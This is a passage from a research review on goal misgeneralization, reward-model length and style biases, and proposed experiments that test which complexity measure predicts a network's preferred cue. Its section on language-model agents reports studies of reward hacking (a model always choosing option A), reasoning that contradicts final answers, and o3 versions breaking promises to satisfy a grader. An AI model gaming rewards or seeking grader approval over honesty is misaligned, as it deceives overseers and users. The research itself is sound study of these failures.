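Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, call a level *distinguishing* if an agent can pursue the proxy goal perfectly there and still do badly on the intended one. These levels serve as disambiguating examples, and the question is how often they must appear before training removes the proxy goal.

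Suppose the cheese is in the corner in 99% of levels, and reaching it earns a reward of 1. An agent that always goes to the corner averages 0.99, which is 0.01 less than a perfect agent. More generally, if rewards range from 0 to 1 and a fraction $\alpha$ of levels are distinguishing, pursuing the proxy instead of the intended goal lowers the average reward by at most $\alpha$. The paper's first theorem follows from this bound. If training can stop anywhere within $\varepsilon$ of the best average reward, and $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, then it can produce an agent that pursues the proxy wherever the two goals conflict.

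The second theorem concerns a different training objective. An agent's *regret* on a level is the difference between the best possible reward and the reward it is expected to get:

$$G(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta)$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent's policy, $\theta$ is the level and $V$ is the expected reward. Under the *minimax regret* objective, an adversary chooses the levels where the agent's regret is highest, and the agent is trained to minimize that regret. The agent that always goes to the corner has a regret of 1 on a distinguishing level, however rare such levels are. A perfect agent that can see the whole level has no regret on any level. An agent trained to within $\varepsilon$ of this ideal therefore has a regret of at most $\varepsilon$ on every level, including those it meets after training.

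Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested both objectives in three grid worlds and varied the share of distinguishing levels from 0.001% to 10%. The table gives the approximate share at which ordinary training produced agents that pursued the intended goal.

| Intended goal | Proxy goal | Distinguishing levels needed |
|---|---|---|
| Reach the cheese | Go to the corner | 10% |
| Reach the cheese | Go to a dish that usually holds the cheese | 1% |
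| Open chests | Collect keys | 10% |

These shares are large compared with the 0.1% of added sentence pairs that eliminated BERT's errors when subject and object were swapped. One reason may be that a classifier gets the right answer with each label, but a missing reward doesn't show an agent where the cheese is. An agent that always goes to the corner has to find the cheese by accident before it can learn from a distinguishing level.

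Training based on regret worked with fewer distinguishing levels. When the proxy was the corner, every version succeeded with only 1% distinguishing levels, because the adversary chose these levels more often than they occurred in the original data. The best version could edit levels and was given the highest possible reward for each one. It succeeded in all three worlds at every non-zero share of distinguishing levels tested. When it had to estimate that reward from the agent's past attempts, it did worse than ordinary training in the keys and chests world. The agent rarely did well on levels with few chests, so the adversary underestimated how much better the agent could have done.

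The theorems show when an agent *can* adopt the proxy without losing much reward, but not whether it will. Abdel Sadek and colleagues say that they do not model the network's preferences, and they did not measure the complexity of the goals. The corner may have been a stronger proxy than the dish because it never moves, but that is a guess.

### Measuring the cues before rewarding the model

Cruz and colleagues repeated Lovering and colleagues' extractability experiment with rewards in place of labels. They gave GPT-2 the beginning of a film review and rewarded it for a positive continuation if the intended cue was present and for a negative one if it was absent. The cues were additions to the prompt, such as a rating out of ten. Before this training, they computed the same ratio of code lengths for each pair of cues. The ratio is higher when the intended cue is easier to extract.

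When both cues always agreed in training, models with higher ratios earned more reward on prompts where the cues disagreed. The most extractable intended cues needed no disambiguating examples. The table shows the three cue pairs that did need such examples among the 24,576 training prompts.

| Intended cue | Proxy | Ratio | Proxy-only prompts needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word "film" instead of "movie" | The prompt begins with "A" | 0.65 | 1% (about 250) |
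| A high rating | The word "review" after the rating | 0.57 | 5% (about 1,230) |
| An even number of spaces | A dash at the start | 0.19 | 50% (about 12,290) |

The last row probably does not show that GPT-2 learned to count spaces, because the right response to a proxy-only prompt is negative and a model that always writes negative text would also do well. When proxy-only prompts were common in this task, the reward on prompts with both cues fell sharply, and Cruz and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to be negative every time. They excluded runs that did badly on prompts with neither cue, but such a model would pass that check.

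Results on prompts with only the intended cue were also mixed. For the rating, training on more proxy-only prompts led to higher rewards, as expected if the model was learning the intended cue. For most of the other hard cues it did not, so the model may have learned a separate response to each kind of prompt it had seen.

A smaller experiment by the same researchers shows how much code length depends on the data. They trained a transformer on strings of ten digits, using the same rules as Lovering and colleagues. The code for "the first and last digits are equal" was about 3.4 times as long as the code for "the string contains a 2". The ratio was about a thousand in Lovering and colleagues' experiment, which used a different network and 50,000 symbols instead of ten.

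These experiments provide the best evidence that a complexity measure can predict which cue a model prefers in reinforcement learning. They are less informative about goals, because the model only has to detect a cue and choose the tone of a short text. Nobody has made comparable measurements for the goals "move right" and "reach the coin".

### Recent language-model agents

Some newer experiments use a proxy so simple that its complexity hardly needs measuring. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) trained language models on multiple-choice maths problems in which the right answer was always option A. After they shuffled the options, Llama 3.1 8B chose A 94% of the time and scored 31%, compared with 25% for guessing. The same model scored 82% without the biased training.

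The rule "always choose A" needs no decision boundary, has a sensitivity of zero and takes only a few bits to state. All these measures therefore predict that every model will adopt it, but the larger Qwen2.5 models mostly continued to solve the problems. A model that already answers correctly gains little extra reward from a shortcut, which might explain this. But Llama 3.1 8B was also good at these problems, so this can't be the whole explanation. The training procedure may have encouraged the shortcut by rewarding the models for single-letter answers before letting them write out their reasoning.

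Some models reasoned correctly and then chose option A anyway. For Qwen2.5-3B, a language-model judge found this in 66% of test answers and a stricter check of the final number found it in 19%, so the true rate is uncertain. Mishra and colleagues give a clear example in which the model's reasoning rejects option A just before the model selects it. Kirichenko and colleagues similarly found that image networks contained information they did not use.

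A proxy can also influence an agent's actions without much affecting its answers. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained an agent on factual questions, which it could answer with a web search, and maths problems, which it could solve by running code. They added an irrelevant tag to every factual question. When they added one such tag, which resembled a web index reference, to school maths problems, the share of searches rose from 0.9% to 40.1%. Accuracy hardly changed (84.4% without the tag and 83.0% with it), so scoring only the answers would not have revealed the proxy.

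Tags that suggested programming had little effect when the researchers attached them to the maths problems in training. The agent was improving at the factual questions but not at the maths, so it may have had little success with code that the tag could become associated with. When the researchers put the programming tags on the factual questions, searches on maths problems rose by at most 3.5 percentage points. All the tags predicted the type of question equally well in training, so the model's existing associations with a tag seem to have made it more available as a cue. Yang and colleagues tracked the agent's progress on each task, but they did not measure the complexity of the tags or how easily the model could extract them.

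The hardest proxy to separate from the intended goal is the approval of the *grader*, the program or model that assigns the reward. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. They trained copies of each version on invented documents describing what the grader rewards. In some documents, the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and in others the reverse is true. They then gave the copies a task that could be completed only by breaking a promise.

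| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, grader said to reward completion | Broke the promise, grader said to reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version's behaviour depended much more on what it had learned about the grader. Højmark and colleagues expect this tendency to grow with more training, because trying to satisfy the grader works in many different tasks. This resembles a description-length argument, since one general rule could replace many specific ones, but the researchers did not measure the length of either kind of rule or how fast the model learned it.

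More varied training data may not remove the proxy goal of satisfying the grader. In CoinRun, the researchers could move the coin and reward the agent only for reaching it. But a model that correctly predicts the grader's judgement will earn the reward on any new example, because that judgement determines the reward. The proxy conflicts with the intended goal in training only when the grader makes a mistake, and the reward then favours the proxy.

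## Length and style in reward models

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a neural network called a *reward model* learns to score answers from people's choices between pairs of answers. People often choose the longer, more heavily formatted or more flattering answer, so a reward model can fit many of its labels by scoring length or style instead of quality. Many reward models rely on these cues, though some newer ones penalise length. Length is simpler than quality by every measure of complexity, so this case does little to show which measure predicts the cue a network adopts.

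### Learning a score from choices

Each training example contains a prompt $x$, the answer that a person preferred, $y_w$, and the other answer, $y_l$. The reward model gives each answer a score $r$. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952, turns the difference between the scores into the probability that the person prefers $y_w$, and training minimises the negative logarithm of that probability:

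$$P(y_w \succ y_l) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))}}, \qquad \text{loss} = -\ln P(y_w \succ y_l)$$

The loss is 0.69 when the two answers have equal scores, 0.13 when the preferred answer scores 2 points higher, and 2.13 when it scores 2 points lower.

Preference labels record only which answer won. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* points out that a single score has to combine helpfulness, honesty, tone, format and length. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) add that many reward functions fit the same choices, so the data may not show whether a cue is part of quality or merely accompanies it.

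Unlike the red squares and blue circles, these examples have no perfect cue. Even quality does not fit every label, because people disagree and make mistakes. The shorter answer also wins often, so length is a much weaker proxy than word overlap was in MNLI.

### How much of the reward is length

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained reward models on three datasets and then trained language models to maximise the reward models' scores. The datasets were WebGPT, which contains human judgments of answers to general questions; Stack, which contains technical answers ranked by upvotes; and RLCD, which contains conversations in which the prompts asked a model for better or worse replies.

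| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the longer answer won | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Reward model's accuracy | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
| Correlation of score with length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Share of reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate after training on the learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate after training on length alone | 56% | 59% | 64% |

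The correlation between length and reward was calculated across eight answers to the same prompt. It was highest on WebGPT, where length predicted the labels least well, so a reward model's reliance on length does not depend only on how well length predicts the labels.

To find how much of the reward gain came from length, Singhal and colleagues grouped answers by length into bands of 20 tokens and compared the scores within each band before and after training. On WebGPT, the scores of answers of similar length barely improved, but training had raised the average length from 100 to 230 tokens, which left few such answers to compare. With a stronger penalty for departing from the original model, the share of the gain not due to length was 15% on WebGPT, 57% on Stack and 19% on RLCD.

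The last row of the table comes from replacing the reward model with a formula that depends only on the number of tokens:

$$R(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\text{length}(y)}{L} - 1\right|$$

where $L$ is a target length. Simulated judges, built from OpenAI's models, compared the trained models' answers with those of the original model. Training on length alone did about as well as training on the learned reward.

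Even if the judges favour length, that cannot be the whole explanation. When Singhal and colleagues took the longest of eight answers from the original model, the win rate was 48% on WebGPT and 52% on RLCD, although these answers were longer than those from the model trained on length. Training for length therefore seems to have changed the content too, perhaps by adding detail.

They also tried removing the cue from the data by discarding pairs until longer and shorter answers won equally often. On Stack, the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.55 to −0.09 and accuracy fell from 70% to 61.9%, so the reward model could learn something besides length. On WebGPT, accuracy fell to 52.6%, close to chance. On RLCD, the correlation stayed at 0.62 even though length no longer predicted the labels. Better answers in RLCD may contain more detail, in which case a model that scores detail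 would still tend to favour longer answers.

### Bold type and lists

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, tested preference models on pairs of answers that differed in only one feature of style, with 200 pairs per feature. A model unaffected by the feature would choose each version half the time. GPT-4 Turbo chose the version with bold text 89.5% of the time and the version with a list 76% of the time. For the reward model FsfairX, the figures were 95.5% and 68.5%. After other researchers retrained FsfairX on data designed to remove several known biases, not including format, its preference for bold text fell to 77.5%, but its preference for lists rose to 84%.

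Zhang and colleagues removed every example with the relevant feature from a preference dataset, then added a few pairs that differed only in that the preferred answer had the feature. The table shows how often the resulting reward models chose the version with the feature.

| Added pairs, as a share of the data | Bold text | List |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51% |
| 0.14% | 61% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66% | 74% |
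| 0.70% | 88% | 77.5% |

The 0.70% dose is at most about 500 pairs. Counterexamples to a proxy can work at similarly small doses, as in the BERT experiments. Here the added pairs are especially informative because nothing else in them can explain the label.

Lists had a larger effect than bold text at low doses, but bold text had the larger effect at the highest dose. When Zhang and colleagues added both kinds of pair in equal numbers, the preference for bold text tended to dominate, so they used twice as many list pairs in their combined experiment. The number of examples a model needs before it starts to use a cue may therefore be a poor predictor of which cue dominates when the training data contain both.

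### Models compared with people

A reward model may favour lists because it has learned that people like them. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* for five cues: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. For each cue, they took 100 questions and had GPT-4o rewrite an answer to each, strengthening the cue and changing as little else as possible. Three people judged each pair of answers, and the researchers compared the majority choice with the choices of four reward models and three language models acting as judges.

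The models disagreed with the majority on 39.4% of pairs. The average correlation between a response having more of a cue and being preferred was +0.36 for a strong reward model and −0.12 for people. So on average people slightly disliked the exaggerated cues that the model rewarded.

The averages hide large differences between cues. The reward models chose the version with a list 89.5% of the time, but people liked lists too, and the models' choices differed from people's on only about 15% of those pairs. For jargon and vagueness, the choices differed more than half the time. The reward models strongly preferred jargon even though it was barely predictive in their training data, where people had picked the answer with jargon in 54.4% of the pairs that differed in it.

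As a remedy, Bharadwaj and colleagues took training pairs in which neither answer had a cue, added the cue to the rejected answer, and trained the reward models further on the modified pairs. The models' average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. Disagreement fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but only 3.4 for length. It rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery.

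These failures are understandable because the new examples always put the cue in the worse answer, so a model trained on them learns that the cue is bad, when the aim was for it to learn that the cue is irrelevant. Before the extra training, the reward models had favoured lists about as often as people did and flattery less often, so any further penalty moved them away from human judgment.

### Newer reward models

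Developers have since tried to remove the preference for length, and some have overcorrected. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models on school maths problems. Each problem had a wrong answer, a correct answer of about the same length, and a wordy correct answer almost three times as long. An older model scored the correct answer above the wrong one much more often when the correct answer was wordy. Several newer models did so less often when it was wordy, and sometimes scored the short wrong answer higher. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) also found that standard reward models gave lower scores to longer answers in mathematical reasoning.

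A raw correlation between a reward model's scores and answer length can mislead. The newer models tended to penalise wordiness when correctness was held fixed, but one model's scores still had a correlation of +0.27 with length across a broad set of ordinary answers, possibly because the longer answers were better.

Reward models also still favour flattery. Fein and colleagues selected questions that each model got right when the user made no suggestion, then added a wrong suggestion from the user. The models favoured the user's wrong answer in 24% to 63% of cases.

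Benchmarks can hide these problems or reward the opposite bias. *UNMASK* found that in one part of RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models, length and heavy formatting are signs of a rejected answer. A model that penalised both would score well there without judging content. *BiasReducer* (2026) tests the conflict more directly, using 1,000 real pairs in which people preferred the shorter answer although the longer one had at least as much formatting.

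Suppressing one cue can also shift reliance to another. When Lamparth and colleagues trained a language model on a reward model's score with an added length penalty, the language model's answers became shorter but also more confident in tone, and its accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels. They also found that none of the 30 published methods they examined for removing such biases reported enough evidence to show that the bias had been removed rather than shifted to another cue.

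### Do people want longer answers?

If people value length for its own sake, a reward model that rewards it is following the intended cue. The best experiment on whether they do is in *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), where practising lawyers compared legal documents that a language model had written at three levels of quality. The better documents were nearly always longer. The researchers then rewrote the weaker document in each pair to make it the longer one, and asked 12 of the lawyers to judge 300 pairs again. The share of choices for the better document fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

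Suppose length adds $L$ to the better document's win rate when that document is longer and subtracts $L$ when it is shorter, while everything else adds $Q$:

$$0.703 = 0.5 + Q + L, \qquad 0.437 = 0.5 + Q - L$$

Then $L$ is 0.133 and $Q$ is 0.070, so length accounts for about 66% of the original advantage over chance. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 44% to 94%. Yang and colleagues also caution that the effect of length isn't purely a bias, because the longer rewrites may have contained more useful material.

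The padding results suggest that this caution matters. Bharadwaj and colleagues showed people answers lengthened with redundant phrases, whereas the lawyers saw new documents with room for more content. "Length" may therefore combine two cues, the amount of content and the amount of padding, and people may want only more content.

Other data point in different directions:

- In a large set of human judgments, *BA-DPO* (2026) found that an answer at least 1.5 times as long as its rival won 73% of the time.
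- For short notes correcting social-media posts, *GitSearch* (2026) found that length did not predict which note people preferred once the analysis took account of who or what wrote it.
- In medical comparisons, *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) found that the preferred answers were longer without being safer.

The preference for formatting seems more clearly human. *What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) found that headings, lists and bold text raised an answer's win rate by 19 percentage points among users of LMArena, a site where people vote between two models' answers. The analysis held length constant.

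No single percentage can therefore measure how much of the length effect is a true preference. Length is easier to separate from quality when answers are objectively right or wrong. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) studied a learned score that fell from 0.88 for the shortest tenth of answers to 0.13 for those at the length limit. Accuracy fell from 0.92 to 0.14, so most of the trend reflected real differences in accuracy. The small remaining bias still affected training. Training on the uncorrected score shortened answers by 35%, while training on the most heavily corrected score lengthened them by 34%.

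### Why the accounts agree about length

Comparing two answers by length requires only one threshold, where their lengths are equal. Length should be easy to decode, because a transformer tracks the position of each token and the last position gives the length. Length also has a short description. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) measures it by counting characters, and measures other style cues by counting paragraph breaks, exclamation marks or bold markers. Length in tokens has zero sensitivity to replacing one token with another, whereas changing one digit can make a maths answer wrong.

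Length is probably also the faster cue to learn, but the evidence is indirect. Singhal and colleagues found that their reward models' most confident predictions followed length, including most of the confident mistakes. They excluded the first pass through the data from this analysis, so it does not show that the models learned length first.

Gradient starvation is a less convincing explanation here than in the earlier experiments. Giving the longer answer a fixed bonus reduces a reward model's loss by at most about 1% to 5% on the three datasets, so the gradient for learning other features stays nearly as large. Quality is probably hard to learn from noisy labels whether or not the model can use length.

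Fein and colleagues removed much of the length bias by deleting one direction from a reward model's activations. In the older model, this cut the correlation between score and length from 0.61 to 0.07. The same method could not reduce flattery (agreement with users' mistakes) without side effects, such as less agreement with users who were right. They therefore class flattery as a more complex bias. Reward models still rely on it, which might seem to distinguish the accounts.

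But a cue that is hard to remove may still be easy to detect. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) used linear classifiers to detect this kind of agreement in language models. Removing it from a reward model may be difficult because agreeing with a user who is right is part of giving a good answer. The paper also tested models after training, so its results don't show how complex the cue was when the reward model began to use it.

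To distinguish the accounts, researchers would need two equally predictive style cues that the measures rank differently. They would also have to use answers of known quality and measure each cue before the two compete. The experiment by Zhang and colleagues already has much of this design. A follow-up could start by mixing equal numbers of bold and list pairs at the 0.14% dose, where lists had the larger effect when each cue was tested alone. If bold text still dominated, the number of examples needed to learn each cue separately would have predicted the wrong cue.

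## Cue pairs on which the measures disagree

Many proxies, such as answer length, are simpler than the intended cue on every measure of complexity, so a network's adoption of one supports all the accounts equally. A better test needs a *dissociating pair*, two cues that rival measures rank in opposite orders. The trap function that Peters and colleagues built comes close, but its less sensitive rule was also slightly more accurate. Cleaner pairs are easy to design on strings of bits because a rule's properties can be calculated, but matching the two cues for learning speed is harder.

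Combining the measures into one score does not resolve their disagreements. *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming for Prediction and Classification of Target Variables* (2026) averages many standard complexity measures into an index to rank test problems. Among the five classification problems with any difficulty, the index ranks a parity problem as the easiest, although a linear classifier makes more errors on it than on almost any other problem in the set.

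### Parities that get harder in every way at once

In *Sometimes less is more*, Paren (2026) built cues with adjustable difficulty. Each cue is a string of bits, and the label depends on whether a hidden half of them contains an even or odd number of ones. In a string of eight bits, for example, the network has to discover which four matter. Lengthening the string makes the cue harder to learn but also changes several other properties.

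| Bits in the string | Relevant bits | Sensitivity | Straight cuts, along the count of ones | Possible sets of relevant bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| 6 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 20 |
| 8 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 70 |
| 10 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 252 |
| 12 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 924 |

Description length increases too, but only slightly. The program is the same apart from the list of relevant bits, and naming one set out of 924 takes about 10 bits, compared with 2.6 bits for one out of 6. If a network adopts the 4-bit cue rather than the 12-bit one, any of these properties could be the reason. Paren predicts that the usual measures of simplicity will be highly correlated except on carefully constructed functions, and uses string length as a single scale of availability.

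One of Paren's side results partly separates sensitivity from the number of possible sets of relevant bits. When a second cue in the input was pure noise, the network had to find 4 relevant bits among 14 to 20. Sensitivity stayed at 4, while the number of possible sets rose from 1,001 to 4,845. Adding possible sets typically had a smaller effect than changing the length of the parity, except when training data were scarce. The number of relevant bits may therefore matter more than the number of possible sets.

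### More examples, slower learning

Paren trained a small transformer and a fully connected network. Both reliably learned strings of up to 16 bits from 8,000 examples of a single noiseless cue, although there are 65,536 possible 16-bit strings. With 80,000 examples, the fully connected network could learn 22-bit strings. The transformer got worse with more data when training stayed at 10,000 steps, as the table shows for 16-bit strings.

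| Different training examples | Transformer's training accuracy | Accuracy on new strings |
|---|---|---|
| 2,400 | 99.7% | 90.2% |
| 8,000 | 99.9% | 100% |
| 24,000 | 97.7% | 99.6% |
| 80,000 | 68.4% | 73.6% |
| New examples at every step | 50.0% | 50.1% |

Training accuracy fell as well, so the transformer was learning slowly rather than overfitting. When Paren increased the number of steps in proportion to the data, the transformer learned 20-bit strings from 240,000 examples. But on 22-bit strings, it still fitted 240,000 examples less well than 24,000, even with ten times as many steps.

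These results help separate the accounts because the rule is the same in every row of the table. Its sensitivity, program length and number of straight pieces stay constant, but the number of steps needed to learn it changes. Researchers can already vary a cue's amplitude to change how fast it is learned without changing its rule. Varying the number of different examples may be another way to do this, though it would affect both cues in a competition, possibly by different amounts.

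The transformer did better than the fully connected network with cues that were sometimes wrong, but worse with long parities. Paren cautions against attributing this to architecture alone, because the transformer had about 35 times as many parameters and the networks also differed in learning rate and regularisation.

Other experiments gave the networks several cues at once. In one, an 8-bit cue was right 85% of the time, while the length and accuracy of a second cue varied. With at least 80,000 examples, both networks learned to use the better cue in every case. In another, five weak cues each matched the label 60% of the time and a sixth cue always matched it. With 8,000 examples, both networks struggled to use the perfect cue once it reached 10 bits. But when each weak cue had only two bits, the networks could use a perfect cue of up to 12 bits.

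That last result is surprising because a two-bit cue of this kind is just the value of one bit, which is simpler than the longer weak cues on every measure, so one might expect it to interfere most. A likely explanation is that five 6-bit cues add 30 varying bits to the input, compared with 10 for five 2-bit cues, and the network can use the extra bits to memorise examples. Lengthening a cue therefore also changes what else the network can use to fit the labels.

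### Majority against XOR

An experiment can separate linearity from sensitivity by pairing a cue that is the majority of nine bits with one that is the XOR of two other bits. The majority is linearly separable, because it depends only on whether the count of ones is above 4.5, but XOR is not. The linearity account therefore predicts that the network will follow the majority.

Sensitivity ranks them the other way. A single flip can change the majority only when the string contains four or five ones. There are 252 such strings out of 512, and in each of them five of the nine possible flips change the answer:

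$$s(\text{majority of 9}) = \frac{252 \times 5}{512} \approx 2.46, \qquad s(\text{XOR of 2}) = 2$$

A difference of 0.46 may be too small to affect a network's choice. The linearly separable cue also needs at least seven bits to be more sensitive than XOR. According to *On Graphs and the Gotsman-Linial Conjecture for d = 2* (2017), no linearly separable rule is more sensitive than the majority of the same number of bits, and the majority of five bits has a sensitivity of only 1.88.

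Majority becomes more sensitive as it takes in more bits, but the number of cuts stays at one. With 25 bits, its sensitivity is 4.03, about twice that of XOR. If sensitivity determines which cue a network adopts, networks should shift towards XOR as the number of bits in the majority increases.

Taking the majority over more bits should not slow early learning much. In Hahn and Rofin's identity, the first thing a network can learn is the part of a rule's squared weights that falls on single bits. That part is 67% of the total for the majority of nine bits and 65% for the majority of 25. An experimenter could therefore raise the sensitivity considerably while keeping the early training signal nearly constant.

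For XOR that part is zero, because neither bit predicts the label by itself. Learning speed therefore also favours the majority, so if a network adopted the majority, the result would not show whether linearity or speed was responsible. One could replace XOR with a rule whose single bits are informative, such as "the first two bits are both ones, or the next two are". No single cut computes this rule exactly, its sensitivity is only 1.5, and each of its bits matches the output 69% of the time, compared with 64% for the majority of nine. But a single cut can get 15 of its 16 cases right, compared with only three of four for XOR, so a defender of linearity could say that the rule is nearly linear. XOR is therefore the better test of linearity, provided the experimenter makes its bits larger to compensate for how slowly networks begin to learn it.

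Kövér and colleagues consider average sensitivity less informative for transformers than the number of strings on which no single-bit flip changes the answer. The majority of nine bits has 260 such strings, and XOR has none. Kövér and colleagues' theorem also eventually rules out parities of any fixed number of bits, including XOR. So if a transformer followed the majority, that would count against average sensitivity but could support their version of the account.

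### Parity against a random table

Parity has a short description but the highest possible sensitivity, so experiments can use it to separate the two measures. Suppose the parity of nine bits, with a sensitivity of 9, competes with a random function of four other bits. The random function assigns a random output to each of the 16 possible inputs and has an expected sensitivity of 2. Usually the shortest way to state such a function is to list its outputs.

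The list is only 16 bits long, about the length of two characters of text. A program for parity needs more bits than that, so it is unclear which rule is shorter. The answer depends on the programming language.

A random function of ten bits solves this problem. Its table has 1,024 entries, but its expected sensitivity is 5, still well below 9. The choice of language also matters less, because there are too few short programs to cover all possible tables. In any language chosen in advance, fewer than one table in a thousand has a program shorter than 1,014 bits, while a program for parity in an ordinary language takes perhaps 100 bits.

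The network should follow parity if program length determines which cue it adopts, and the table if sensitivity does.

A network might still learn parity as a table, because nine bits have only 512 combinations and a training set of 8,000 examples would contain each one about 16 times. The network might then prefer parity only because its table is smaller. One of Paren's 16-bit cues would avoid this problem. It has a sensitivity of 8, and both of Paren's networks learned it from 8,000 examples, far fewer than the number of possible strings. Naming its relevant bits adds only about 14 bits to the program.

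### Random weights against parity

The majority rule gives every input bit the same weight, so it is both linear and short to state. Unequal weights make the rule longer to state, but it still needs only one linear cut. Suppose an experimenter draws 40 integer weights at random between −127 and 127 and sets the label to 1 when the weighted sum of 40 input bits, each coded as +1 or −1, is positive. Stating the weights takes about 320 bits.

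The competing cue could be the parity of four other bits. Computing it takes four thresholds on the number of ones, but only a short program. The two cues have similar sensitivity, about 4.4 for the weighted sum and 4 for the parity. Linearity therefore predicts that the network will follow the weighted sum, description length predicts that it will follow the parity, and sensitivity predicts only a slight preference for the parity.

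The figure of 320 bits may overstate the difference, because rounding the weights to half as many bits would change few of the labels, and the two-part code would need extra bits only to correct those. Learning speed again favours the linear cue, because each of its bits weakly predicts the label, while no single bit of the parity predicts it at all. The result would therefore be more informative if the network adopted parity, since neither linearity nor learning speed predicts that. If it adopted the weighted sum, that would be evidence against program length but would not distinguish linearity from learning speed.

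### When the network supplies the language

Mingard, Seier and colleagues (2025), in *Characterising the Inductive Biases of Neural Networks on Boolean Data*, studied small networks for which formulas in *disjunctive normal form* (DNF) are a natural language for measuring description length. A DNF formula is a list of conditions joined by "or". XOR, for example, is "the first bit is 1 and the second is 0, or the first is 0 and the second is 1". The length of a formula is the number of times bits appear in it, which is four for XOR. Every weight in the first layer of these networks is −1, 0 or 1, and each hidden unit checks one condition, so the weights can be read directly as a formula.

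This language changes the ranking of several of the cues above. The shortest formula for the majority of nine bits has to list all 126 sets of five bits, which makes 630 mentions. The parity of nine bits takes 2,304 mentions, while a function of four bits never needs more than 32. Parity was treated as the shorter rule when it was compared with a four-bit table, but in this language it is at least 72 times as long.

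Which cue counts as simpler also depends on the language used to describe the cues. *When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (2025) builds rules from parities and measures a rule's complexity by its degree, the number of bits in the largest product it needs. The majority of nine bits and the parity of nine bits both have degree 9, so they are equally complex by this measure, although a single linear cut can compute only the majority.

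Mingard (2025) reports in *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks* that, among DNF networks with random weights and four inputs, parities were rarer than other functions with formulas of the same length. So description length did not fully determine how much of parameter space a rule filled, even when measured in the network's own description language.

Mingard then trained networks with seven inputs on parities of different sizes, using up to 96 of the 128 possible strings. Without weight decay, the networks eventually learned parities of up to four bits but never did better than chance on parities of six or seven bits. On the parity of all seven bits, more training data lowered accuracy on new strings.

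The explanation is that two rules fit the same training data. Suppose the target is the parity of four bits and the training set contains all eight strings whose first bit is 0. The full parity and the parity of the last three bits both fit every training label, but the three-bit parity has a shorter formula. It is wrong on all eight remaining strings, where the first bit is 1, so a learner that chooses the shortest formula scores 0% on them.

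These experiments do not show which measure is best. Mingard trained each network on one target function, with no second cue designed to compete with it. The shorter rule in this example is also less sensitive than the full parity, so it is simpler by both measures. Most of the training used random sampling instead of gradient descent because the weights could take only three values.

The same work suggests a pair of cues on which two estimates of description length, Lempel-Ziv complexity and formula length, disagree. Each cue is a function whose outputs, listed in order, form a string of zeros and ones. If the string repeats 0100, the function depends on only two input bits, so its formula has length 2 however many inputs there are. If the string repeats 01001, it is about as easy to compress, but the five-digit pattern does not line up with the input bits, so the formula gets longer as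 inputs are added. A competition between two such cues could show which measure better predicts a network's choice.

### Matching the cues

Both cues should be right equally often, but noise can make one less accurate than the other. Peters and colleagues use the fact that if each bit flips with probability p, a rule's output changes with probability at most p times its sensitivity. With 1% of bits flipped, the XOR of two bits would still match the label 98% of the time, while the parity of nine bits would match it only 92% of the time. A network might then adopt the less sensitive cue because it was more accurate. Paren avoids this by first deciding whether a cue should be wrong on a given example and, if so, flipping exactly one relevant bit.

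Equal amplitude can mean that every bit has the same size or that each cue has the same total size (Euclidean norm). If every bit is +1 or −1, the nine-bit cue contributes more to the input than the two-bit XOR cue. Multiplying the XOR bits by about 2.1 makes the total sizes equal. Both versions are worth running because networks are so responsive to amplitude.

Researchers should also train a network on each cue alone, with the other cue's bits present but random, and record how many steps and examples it needs. These numbers will usually differ between the cues even when the amplitudes are equal, so to separate speed from complexity, researchers also need a version of the experiment in which they adjust the amplitudes until the learning times match.

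Decodability has to be measured in the untrained network, using the same architecture and starting weights as in the competition. A wide random layer may already contain units from which a linear classifier can decode XOR, so widening the network could make XOR more decodable without changing XOR's number of straight pieces. These two measures usually agree, so varying the width could help show which one better predicts the cue a network adopts, though width may also affect how fast the network learns.

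Five training runs are too few to measure a preference that varies with the random seed. If networks adopt one cue 80% of the time, all five runs will adopt it about a third of the time, and the preference will look absolute. Peters and colleagues ran each model 300 times, with random starting weights and training settings, so they could report that the median transformer beat the best LSTM on noisy majorities.

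Experiments need to cover several architectures because LSTMs and transformers rank parities in opposite orders. The activation function also matters. Teney and colleagues searched for better activation functions and found that the best ones for image classification were nearly identical to the standard choices, while some algorithmic and tabular tasks benefited from functions that favour more complex rules. Results from ReLU networks on bit strings may therefore not apply to networks with other activation functions.

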